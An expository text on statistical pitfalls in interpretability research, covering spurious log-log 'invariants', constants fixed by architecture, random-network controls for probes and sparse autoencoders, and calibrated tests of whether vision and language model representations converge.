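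The evolutionary biologist Eric Charnov proposed that certain ratios between life-history traits hardly differ between species. One example is a young mammal's weight at weaning divided by its mother's weight. If this ratio always equals c, then ln(weaning weight) = ln(mother's weight) + ln c, a straight line with slope 1. Researchers therefore plotted one logarithm against the other and took a slope near 1 with a high R² as evidence of an "invariant". R², the share of variation that the fitted line explains, was usually between 0.70 and 0.97 in these studies, compared with about 0.05 in the average study in ecology or evolution.

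In 2005, four biologists showed that random ratios produce the same plot. They simulated 50 species with very different maternal weights and gave each species a ratio of weaning weight to maternal weight drawn at random from between 0 and 1. The slope was statistically indistinguishable from 1, and R² was 0.94. Over 1,000 repetitions, R² averaged 0.90. A weaned animal weighs less than its mother, so if mothers' weights differ by a factor of several million, they account for most of the variation in their offspring's weights.

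The same thing can happen when neither quantity is part of the other. Suppose a bird lays E eggs over Y adult years. Its yearly clutch is E/Y and its yearly mortality rate is about 1/Y, so the clutch equals E times the mortality rate. If E is unrelated to Y, a log-log plot of clutch against mortality has an expected slope of 1, because both quantities contain Y. The four biologists calculated that the shared Y alone would give Charnov's bird data an R² of 0.84, the value Charnov had found. One reviewer had described the ratio of mortality to clutch size as roughly 0.2 in species as different as the tree sparrow and the albatross, but in the data it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

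### Why a random ratio gives a straight line

Let x be the size of a model, y an observable, and c = y/x. Suppose c varies from model to model but is independent of x. Taking logarithms gives

ln y = ln x + ln c.

Let V be the variance of ln x. Since ln c is independent of ln x, the covariance of ln x and ln y is also V, and the expected slope is V/V = 1. The variance of ln y is V + var(ln c), of which the line accounts for V, so

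R² = V / (V + var(ln c)).

None of this requires c to be nearly constant. R² also depends on the range of model sizes, so adding one very large model to a study can raise R² without making c more constant.

For example, let c be uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, so var(ln c) is about 0.058. If the sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a k-fold range, the variance of log size is V = (ln k)²/12. A 50-fold range gives V ≈ 1.28 and R² ≈ 0.96, even though c is random. For the position of a layer in models with 12 to 80 layers, V is about 0.30 and R² is about 0.84, although the layer could be anywhere from 24 to 56 in the 80-layer model.

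| How c varies between models | R², 12 to 80 layers | R², 50-fold range | R², 1,000-fold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Uniform between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation of 5% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The right test measures the spread of c itself and checks whether c has a trend. Regressing ln c on ln x gives the old slope minus 1, so if the ratio has no trend, the slope is near 0. R² is also near 0, because size no longer appears on both sides.

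In four Qwen2.5 models, Hu and colleagues' first procedure for measuring effective depth gave a fairly steady fraction of total depth, between 0.58 and 0.69, while the fraction from their second procedure drifted upwards. Plotting effective depth against total depth on log-log axes gives a slope of 1.07 (R² = 0.98) for the first procedure and 1.10 (R² = 0.97) for the second. A reader who saw only these plots would think the two fractions were equally constant.

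Whether 0.58 to 0.69 is a narrow range depends on what the values could otherwise have been. Four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would lie that close together about 0.5% of the time, and four drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9 would do so about 7% of the time. The four biologists saw the same difficulty in choosing a null model for animals, and recommended comparing a proposed invariant with other unitless ratios that nobody believes to be constant. Manek's measurements allow such a comparison. In the same four models, the best layer for detecting a test prompt ranged from 0.02 to 0.96 of the depth. Relative depths can therefore vary widely, which makes the narrow range from Hu and colleagues' first procedure more informative.

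### No trend, or hardly any variation

Savage, White, Charnov and colleagues (2006) objected in *Comment on “The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories”* that the argument confused two definitions of invariance and that its null model did not match the observed data. One definition requires only that a ratio not change systematically with size, even if it varies widely between species. The other requires the ratio to stay within a narrow range.

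Nee, Colegrave and colleagues (2006) accepted the distinction in *Response to Comment on “The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories”*, agreeing that a log-log regression can detect the absence of a trend. But they thought this was a weak finding, since the ratio of two quantities shows no trend whenever one is a random fraction of the other. They argued that a narrow range of ratios would be interesting, but that the regression can't show one. They also denied that their argument depended on a uniform distribution, and the derivation supports them, because only the variance of ln c appears in the formula. If real ratios cluster more tightly than the null model predicts, that is evidence of constancy, but it comes from the distribution of the ratios, not from the slope.

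For neural networks, the two kinds of invariance support different predictions. If a concept's relative depth has no trend but varies between 0.3 and 0.7, its average over many larger models should be near 0.5. But someone placing a probe in a particular 80-layer model would still have 33 layers to choose from.

Babich Morrow, Ernest and Kerkhoff (2021) later tested three of Charnov's ratios directly in *Macroevolution of dimensionless life-history metrics in tetrapods*, regressing their logarithms on the logarithm of body mass in amphibians, reptiles, mammals and birds. The size of offspring relative to adults fell with body mass in all four groups. The slope in mammals was −0.16, so a tenfold increase in mass multiplies the ratio by about 0.69, and a millionfold increase would reduce it to about a ninth. But adult lifespan relative to age at maturity had no detectable trend in mammals.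 The regressions allowed for shared ancestry because closely related species, like models from one family, are not independent data points.

Pooling different groups can also create a slope of 1. Hallmann and Griebeler (2020), in *An identification of invariants in life history traits of amphibians and reptiles*, found a slope of 1.03 between age at maturity and offspring size across amphibians. The slope was 1.23 in frogs and 0.92 in salamanders, so they judged the pooled result to be an artefact of averaging two relationships. Fitting one line through several model families could produce a false constant in the same way.

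### Numbers that the architecture fixes

The architecture of a transformer keeps some quantities constant, whether or not the analysis involves a ratio. Many transformers normalise the residual stream before each block by dividing the vector of d numbers by its root-mean-square. The squares of the entries then average 1, so the vector's length is √d. Length divided by √d is therefore 1 in every layer of every such model, trained or not, until learned scaling factors change the entries.

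Attention shares must sum to one, which is a similar constraint. In a model that reads from left to right, a head that spreads its attention evenly at token i gives 1/i of it to the previous token. On a ten-token sentence, Trott's previous-token score for such a head is about 0.21, whatever the size of the model. This can't explain Trott's results, because the score changed sharply during training. But a score of 0.21 at every model size would not be evidence of learning.

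High-dimensional geometry can also produce power laws with almost no scatter. The mean squared overlap between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is exactly 1/d. If we choose axes so that the first vector lies along axis 1, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates have equal averages and sum to 1, so each averages 1/d. A log-log plot of mean squared overlap against d is therefore a line of slope −1, the same slope as for the token directions in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

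McCann's comparison of seeds provides another example. The distance between a rotation matrix Q and the identity is

√(2d − 2·tr Q),

where tr Q is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation in many dimensions, tr Q is close to zero compared with d, so the distance is about √(2d). At width 512 this is 32, almost exactly what McCann measured. If seeds also differ by random rotations at other widths, a study of several widths would find a power law with exponent 0.5 and hardly any noise. The exponent would confirm that the rotations look random, but it would reveal nothing about the features that the models had learned.

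### Dead salmon and random networks

Some effects of architecture have no formula. Researchers can find them by running the whole analysis on an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the brain appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any interpretability analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

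The paper's own example is BERT, an early language model from Google, with every weight randomised. The network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and the analysis averaged its activations over each sentence. In several layers, the main directions of variation were correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and notes that doing so would leave none of these correlations significant. The probe result is harder to dismiss, because words such as "terrible" predict sentiment and a random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains.

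The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with random networks, and not with random guessing. A researcher computes a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole procedure on B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1).

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of random networks, B. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 random networks and about 0.01 with 100.

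The choice of baseline changed the conclusions in three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not score significantly better than the random networks at any layer. At a threshold of 5%, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well at each layer. The advantage did grow in later layers. In the second, probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, and a linear probe can still read it after the embeddings pass through random layers.

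The third experiment measured how well a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights in the other layers. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the difference in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' results, which is overwhelming evidence that training had an effect. Most of the structure the probe finds was present before the first transformer layer.

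The same test works for a pattern across sizes. T can be the exponent fitted to a whole model family, and each random draw then replaces every model in the family with a randomised copy. This is more informative than testing each size separately, because trained models could score higher than randomised ones at every size while both scale with the same exponent.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

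Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on several randomised versions of it. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third was the original model before its first training step. As a negative control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for each token, so a repeated token got a different embedding each time.

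A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It next received texts with some tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether those tokens were the ones that activate the feature. An AUROC near 1 means the explanation predicts the activations well. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the negative control was close to chance, so a high score doesn't require a trained network.

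The AUROC rose with model size in the trained networks and in all the randomised ones. Anyone who studied only the trained models could have reported that features become more interpretable with scale. Heap and colleagues suggest that the rise comes from using larger autoencoders, which learn narrower features that are easier to describe. They used 64 features for every dimension of the residual stream, which gives 32,768 features in the smallest model and 262,144 in the largest.

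The gap between trained and random networks was also narrower at 6.9 billion parameters than in the smaller models. Randomised versions of the smaller models had relatively low scores, which fits earlier work on one-layer transformers, where the score separated trained from random networks well. A control on a small model therefore can't replace one on a large model.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. This entropy is low when a feature responds to one token and high when it responds to many. It increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. One feature in a random network responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", a pattern that is easy to describe but has nothing to do with meaning. Only the trained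 networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

Heap and colleagues offer two reasons why random networks might contain such features. Text may already consist of sparse features, which random layers preserve. If an activation is x = D·z + ε, where z is a sparse list of features, D contains their directions and ε is noise, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

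W·x = (W·D)·z + W·ε.

The same sparse features remain, but in different directions. Random layers may also create sparse structure. In a toy experiment, random networks made even structureless Gaussian inputs easier to reconstruct from a few features. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating sparsity matters more in transformers. They tested a single model family and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks. They also cite work on chess-playing transformers, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

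The sparse autoencoder used for the measurement also needs a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder. One version fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. Another did the same with the weights that determine when a feature activates. A third trained the feature directions but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing information stored in the model.

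The third version leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8²) in new directions. The stricter versions are therefore better evidence that an autoencoder's scores can be high without learned features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones. A reconstruction score can therefore stay the same across model sizes even if the autoencoders miss most of the features at every size.

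### What each control rules out

Replacing every weight is one way to build a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, each suited to a different question.

| Control | What it destroys | What it rules out if the pattern disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | Everything the model learned | The architecture, the text and the measure are enough to produce the pattern |
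| Randomise all layers but keep the embeddings | Everything learned after the embeddings | The pattern is already in the embeddings |
| Reinitialise a single block | What that block learned | The rest of the network produces the pattern without it |
| Rotate the activations at random | Alignment with individual channels | Only distances and angles between activations matter |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | What the model learned later | The pattern was already there at that stage |

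A fully randomised control can keep the weights at their initial scale or match the scale of the trained weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models before their first training step differed more from the trained models than re-randomised ones did, particularly in the size of the autoencoders' activations. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. An observable that depends on scale could therefore differ between a trained model and its starting point even if the model had learned nothing relevant. Matching the variance of each weight matrix removes that explanation, but it also keeps one product of training in the control. Using both controls shows whether the scale of the weights affects the observable.

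Reinitialising one block is more specific but harder to interpret. The later blocks were trained with that block's learned output and now receive something unfamiliar. If the pattern disappears, the block may have produced it, or the later blocks may have stopped working properly. Reinitialising different blocks in turn gives some idea of how much damage any such change causes.

A random rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations, so it has no effect on some observables. For example, a linear probe retrained on rotated activations gives the same score if its penalty treats all directions alike. Every random rotation then gives the observed value, so the p-value is 1 however much the network has learned. Rotation is useful when a claim is about individual neurons, such as a count of the neurons two models share. If the count stays the same after rotation, it can't depend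 on those particular neurons.

Partly trained checkpoints show when a pattern appears. Trott's previous-token heads, for example, formed only during training, so neither the architecture nor the initial weights can explain them. To compare checkpoints across sizes, a researcher needs a rule for matching them, such as equal training tokens or equal loss. Two models trained on the same number of tokens may have very different losses, so an observable could look constant under one rule but not the other.

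Shuffling the labels or inputs is also a control, but it tests the data and the analysis more than the network. None of the controls in the table requires training a new language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that rotating activations or reinitialising a block takes at most one forward pass (one run of the model on the inputs). Repeating the analysis, such as training a new autoencoder for every random network, can take much more computation.

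### Constants that owe nothing to training

A pattern that also appears in random networks may still be real. The √(2d) distance between random rotations holds at any width and has a mathematical proof, which few empirical laws in interpretability have. It is a conserved observable by the definition used here, because the reason for it also applies to sizes nobody has measured. But it is a fact about geometry, so it isn't evidence that models of all sizes learn the same features.

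Such constants can serve as baselines for learned structure. The geometric law gives the typical overlap between random directions at every width, so a researcher can judge whether an overlap of 0.1 is large. At width 512 it is a little over twice the typical value of 0.044, and at width 4,096 it is more than six times the typical value of 0.016.

Comparing a trained model with a random network shows how much the trained layers added, but not what information the model uses. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation when it preserves or amplifies the structure of its input, and that an autoencoder may describe this computation faithfully. Later layers can use the geographical information in Pythia's embeddings even though they did not create it. Testing whether they do requires an intervention, such as removing the information and measuring the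 effect on the output.

For a claim about learning, the quantity to follow across sizes is therefore the difference between the trained and random results. This difference can change even when the trained result is constant. Suppose trained models score 0.85 at every size, while random ones rise from 0.60 in the smallest to 0.80 in the largest. The contribution of training has then fallen from 0.25 to 0.05. If the score has a ceiling near 0.85, the ceiling may have caused the fall, and the larger models may have learned just as much as the smaller ones. A researcher would need a measure with more room at the top, such as Heap and colleagues' entropy, to distinguish a ceiling effect from a real drop in learning.

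## Chance baselines that grow with model size: the claim that representations converge

Measuring an untrained network shows how much of a result does not come from training. Comparing two trained networks requires a different baseline, the similarity that two unrelated networks would show by chance. If that baseline rises with model size, larger models will look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Researchers have argued over this problem with regard to the best-known claim of this kind, that neural networks come to share one representation of the world as they grow.

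### The Platonic hypothesis and its two measures

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions are like those shadows because both are partial records of the same events, and a good enough model of either would recover the events. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to have converged more, because few representations work for many tasks, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

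The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed each image and a language model processed its caption, so every item had two lists of activations. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations agreed with those of vision models. This result relates agreement to capability, which tends to rise with size within a model family but is not the same as size.

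The dispute turns on two measures of agreement. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), let X be a table with one row per image and one column per channel in a layer of the vision model, and let Y be the same table for the captions and the language model. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when the two models agree on how similar the items are to one another across the whole collection. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating the activations or multiplying them by a constant leaves it unchanged.

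Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) depends only on which items lie closest to each other. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in the vision model, and N_Y(i) is the same set in the language model, then

mKNN = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. Their best result was about 0.16, which means the two models shared, on average, about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. They left open whether this was strong agreement reduced by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

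### How width and depth raise the score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that increasing either a model's width or its depth can raise similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated.

To see the effect of width, suppose that every entry of X and Y is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Take one column from each table. Their true covariance is zero, but in a sample of n items it comes out slightly above or below zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). If the models have widths d_x and d_y, there are d_x·d_y such pairs of columns. Squares can't cancel each other, so the expected total is

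E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1),

where C = XᵀY/(n − 1) is the table of covariances. CKA divides this total by a term that also grows with width, but more slowly as long as the width is small compared with n. For normally distributed entries and two models of equal width d, the result is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, two unrelated models of width 768 would score about 0.43, and two of width 4,096 would score about 0.80.

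Real activations have a lower baseline because their channels are correlated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible shuffles of the captions:

average CKA = √(P_X·P_Y) / (n − 1).

P is a layer's effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the activations along their main directions. It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. The chance baseline therefore grows with model size only in model families whose effective dimension does.

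Width also inflates CKA when two models really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two tables share part of their signal and their true CKA is below 1, the measured CKA still goes to 1 as the width goes to infinity with the number of items fixed. This happens because all items end up almost equally far apart in both models.

The baseline for mKNN doesn't depend on model width. Like the overlap of two unrelated circuits, it equals the share of candidates selected. Each item has k neighbours selected from the other n − 1 items, so the baseline is k/(n − 1). For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, this is 0.0098.

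Depth matters because researchers report the highest score among M layer pairs, where M is the product of the two models' depths. Suppose chance scores have mean μ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that at least one of the M scores exceeds μ + t is then at most M·exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound equals 1 at t = σ·√(2 ln M), so the expected maximum can exceed the mean by up to about that amount. Independent normal scores approach this limit. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, so searching them is like searching fewer independent pairs.

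The limit grows slowly with depth. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 layer pairs, which gives a limit of about 3.4σ, while a 40-layer and an 80-layer model have 3,200 pairs and a limit of about 4.0σ. The effect is larger when depth and width increase together, as they usually do, because the search then covers layers with higher chance scores.

### Calibration by shuffling the captions

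Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance baseline directly for each pair of models.

1. Compute the score for every layer pair and record the largest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image has a random partner, and use the same shuffle in every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the score for every layer pair and record the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
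5. Pool T with the shuffled maxima and take the 95th percentile of the pool as the threshold τ.
6. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. The p-value uses the same formula as in the previous section, with shuffled maxima replacing the random networks' scores.

Step 3 has to repeat the whole search because T is the maximum over M layer pairs, so a fair comparison is with the maximum over the same number of unrelated pairs. If 288 unrelated layer pairs were tested separately at the 5% level, about 14 would pass. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave scores that rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the rise. Using the same shuffle for all layers also matters because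 it preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. Statisticians have used this correction, known as maxT, since the 1990s.

The correction takes little compute for CKA and mKNN, because a shuffle only relabels the items. For CKA, 200 shuffles take about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on one older graphics card. The correction assumes that the items are interchangeable, so if a dataset contains groups of related images, the shuffles have to preserve the group structure. Shuffling leaves both trained networks intact, so unlike a comparison with untrained networks, it can't show whether learning produced the match.

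### What survived in 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability rankings and their agreement with the vision models.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
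| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (distance left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a subset of 48 pairs. The trend in the measures that use the whole collection mostly disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours was unaffected. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared video models with language models.

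They also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA that counts only very close items and so depends on exact distances within a neighbourhood. After calibration, most pairs of models did no better than chance. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours.

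The drop for linear CKA is less decisive than 204 pairs would suggest, because the pairs contain only 12 language models and so only 12 distinct capability values. With 12 independent points, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.81, which includes both no trend and a strong one.

### Calibration can remove a real trend

Shi and colleagues found a further problem that arises when layers have different chance baselines. Suppose two models match best in their middle layers, with a CKA of 0.40 against a chance baseline of 0.10, while their last layers score 0.38 against a baseline of 0.35. The shuffled maxima come from the last layers and lie near 0.35, so the observed maximum of 0.40 gives a calibrated score of about (0.40 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.08, even though the middle layers score 0.30 above their own baseline. If the last layers of a larger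 model have a baseline of 0.38 and nothing else changes, the calibrated score falls to 0.03.

The test is still valid in that unrelated models pass it no more than 5% of the time, but the calibrated score is a poor measure of how agreement changes with size. Shi and colleagues checked this in four model families, using the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
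|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the baseline. When fixed layers were compared instead, either halfway through the models or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. The paper concludes that global convergence is still an open question.

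Their evidence is also limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend in either family can have a p-value below 1/6. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it wouldn't. The mismatch between layers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

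How the activations are prepared before comparison may matter even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before scaling each item's activations to length one. With this clipping, and with the chance average subtracted, the middle layers of BLOOMZ models had trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, so this small change reversed even the neighbour trend, which calibration had left unchanged.

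You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the contrast between local and global agreement. Unlike mKNN, CKA covers the whole collection, but it also depends on numerical similarities and not just on which items are related. To separate these two differences, they linked all the items into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length that connects everything. Two models agree if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. After calibration, this agreement generally rose with model capacity, as mKNN did. Requiring the lengths to match as well weakened the trend, both in the trees and among nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on relations between items at every scale, but much less on distances.

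However, the tree is less global than it seems, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but showed no clear trend with model size.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million items

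Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether the surviving measure is local. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are about the closest 1%. For a photograph of a car, they may include other wheeled objects, because the collection has nothing closer. Two models can share such neighbours and still differ in which cars they represent as most similar.

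They compared DINOv2-base, a vision model trained without captions, with OpenLLaMA-3B. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set in which each model looks for neighbours. With k = 10 neighbours, agreement fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in a gallery of 15 million items. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Agreement was stable when k grew in proportion to the gallery, at n/100.

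Some decline might be inevitable because a larger gallery contains more near-ties, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that share a modality. As the gallery grew to a million items, the single nearest neighbour matched between 59 and 62% of the time for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 35 and 45% for two sizes of DINOv2. Agreement within a modality fell by at most a factor of two, while agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell by a factor of about 50.

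They also ruled out several other explanations. The decline persisted when they reselected the best layers for each gallery size, when they used larger models or models from other families, and when they had a language model rewrite a million captions at about 500 words each. The longer captions raised agreement at every gallery size, but it still fell as the gallery grew.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern on another set of images. As the gallery grew from 256 to 16,384 items, the median agreement between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. On a log-log plot the slope was −0.57, compared with −0.21 for pairs of vision models and −0.01 for Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Chance agreement has a slope of −1, since it equals k/(n − 1). Shi and colleagues interpret the fall as at least partly a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest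 neighbours are closer to it in a larger gallery. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' argument that full convergence requires agreement at short distances.

Whether agreement rises with capability also depends on the scale. At k = 10 in the gallery of a million items, better language models no longer agreed with DINOv2 much more than weaker ones did, but the trend returned at k = n/100. The rise is therefore in agreement about the closest 1% of items, which the original test could not have distinguished from agreement about finer detail.

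Koepke and colleagues also found a weakness in mKNN itself when they took captions with one matching image each and added up to 11 more images per caption. Agreement under mKNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's nearest neighbors in the vision model now included other images of the same caption, which had no counterpart in the language model. Because the models had not changed, Koepke and colleagues treat the drop as a limitation of the measure and not as evidence against convergence.

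### The trend in newer language models

The Platonic hypothesis also makes a prediction about models that did not yet exist in 2024, namely that more capable language models will agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line for the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, with benchmark score on one axis and mKNN on the other. They then used the line to predict the agreement of 36 newer models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both from 2025. The measure of success was

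R² = 1 − (squared errors of the old line) / (squared deviations from the new models' mean).

R² is 1 if the line predicts the new models perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as predicting their average every time, and negative if it does worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R² in the 19 original models | R² in the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday inference | 0.75 | 0.30 |
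| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The R² of −1.75 for GSM8K means that the old line's squared errors were 2.75 times those of predicting the average. On all four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, agreement levelled off where the line kept rising. The trend partly held for text prediction and everyday inference, which are closest to what language models learn in their main training. The GSM8K line explained only a third of the variation even in the models used to fit it.

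The line also failed for 25 recent models that had no further training to follow instructions or reason, with R² between −1.34 and −5.11 on the same four benchmarks. Many newer models have had such training, and it might have moved their representations away from those of vision models, but it can't explain the failure in these 25. Calibrated CKA gave negative values on all six benchmarks. According to Koepke and colleagues, Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN because the CKA trend was weak even in the original models.

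These failures are stronger evidence against the prediction about capability than against a law about size. A newer model can outperform a much larger old one, so agreement may stop rising with benchmark scores even if it still depends on parameters or width in the same way. The vision models also stayed the same throughout, and using fixed vision models can limit agreement. The result was similar for all four sizes of DINOv2, but Koepke and colleagues did not test newer vision and language models together.

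### Passing the null test and confirming the hypothesis

Both critiques find that vision and language models resemble each other more than expected by chance, that the neighbour agreement in the original 1,024 pairs does not result from width or depth, and that the evidence does not establish that the models converge on one complete representation.

Gröger and colleagues interpret the neighbour agreement as local structure that persists where global structure does not. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap. Gröger and colleagues varied the number of neighbours only from 10 to 100, so they never tested anything finer than the closest 1%. Results from the larger galleries support Koepke and colleagues on this point.

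The two groups' findings on global structure can both be true because they partly measured different things. Gröger and colleagues denied that agreement rises with capability, while Koepke and colleagues found a high level of agreement on one measure. Using ImageNet, a collection of images sorted into 1,000 classes, Koepke and colleagues added detailed captions and found that calibrated CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of its value between two vision models. A stricter measure, which compares the full ranking of distances between items, reached only 51 to 58%.

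Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique, though Koepke and colleagues thank Huh's co-author Phillip Isola for discussing their disagreements openly. The critiques have not settled opinion in the field. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

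Some of the confusion is about what a null test can establish. All 204 pairs of models passed the permutation test at p < 0.05 with both CKA and mKNN, and most had p-values of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. This rules out the hypothesis that the models in a pair are unrelated, but it equally supports every hypothesis that predicts some relation, including ones much weaker than the Platonic or Aristotelian hypothesis.

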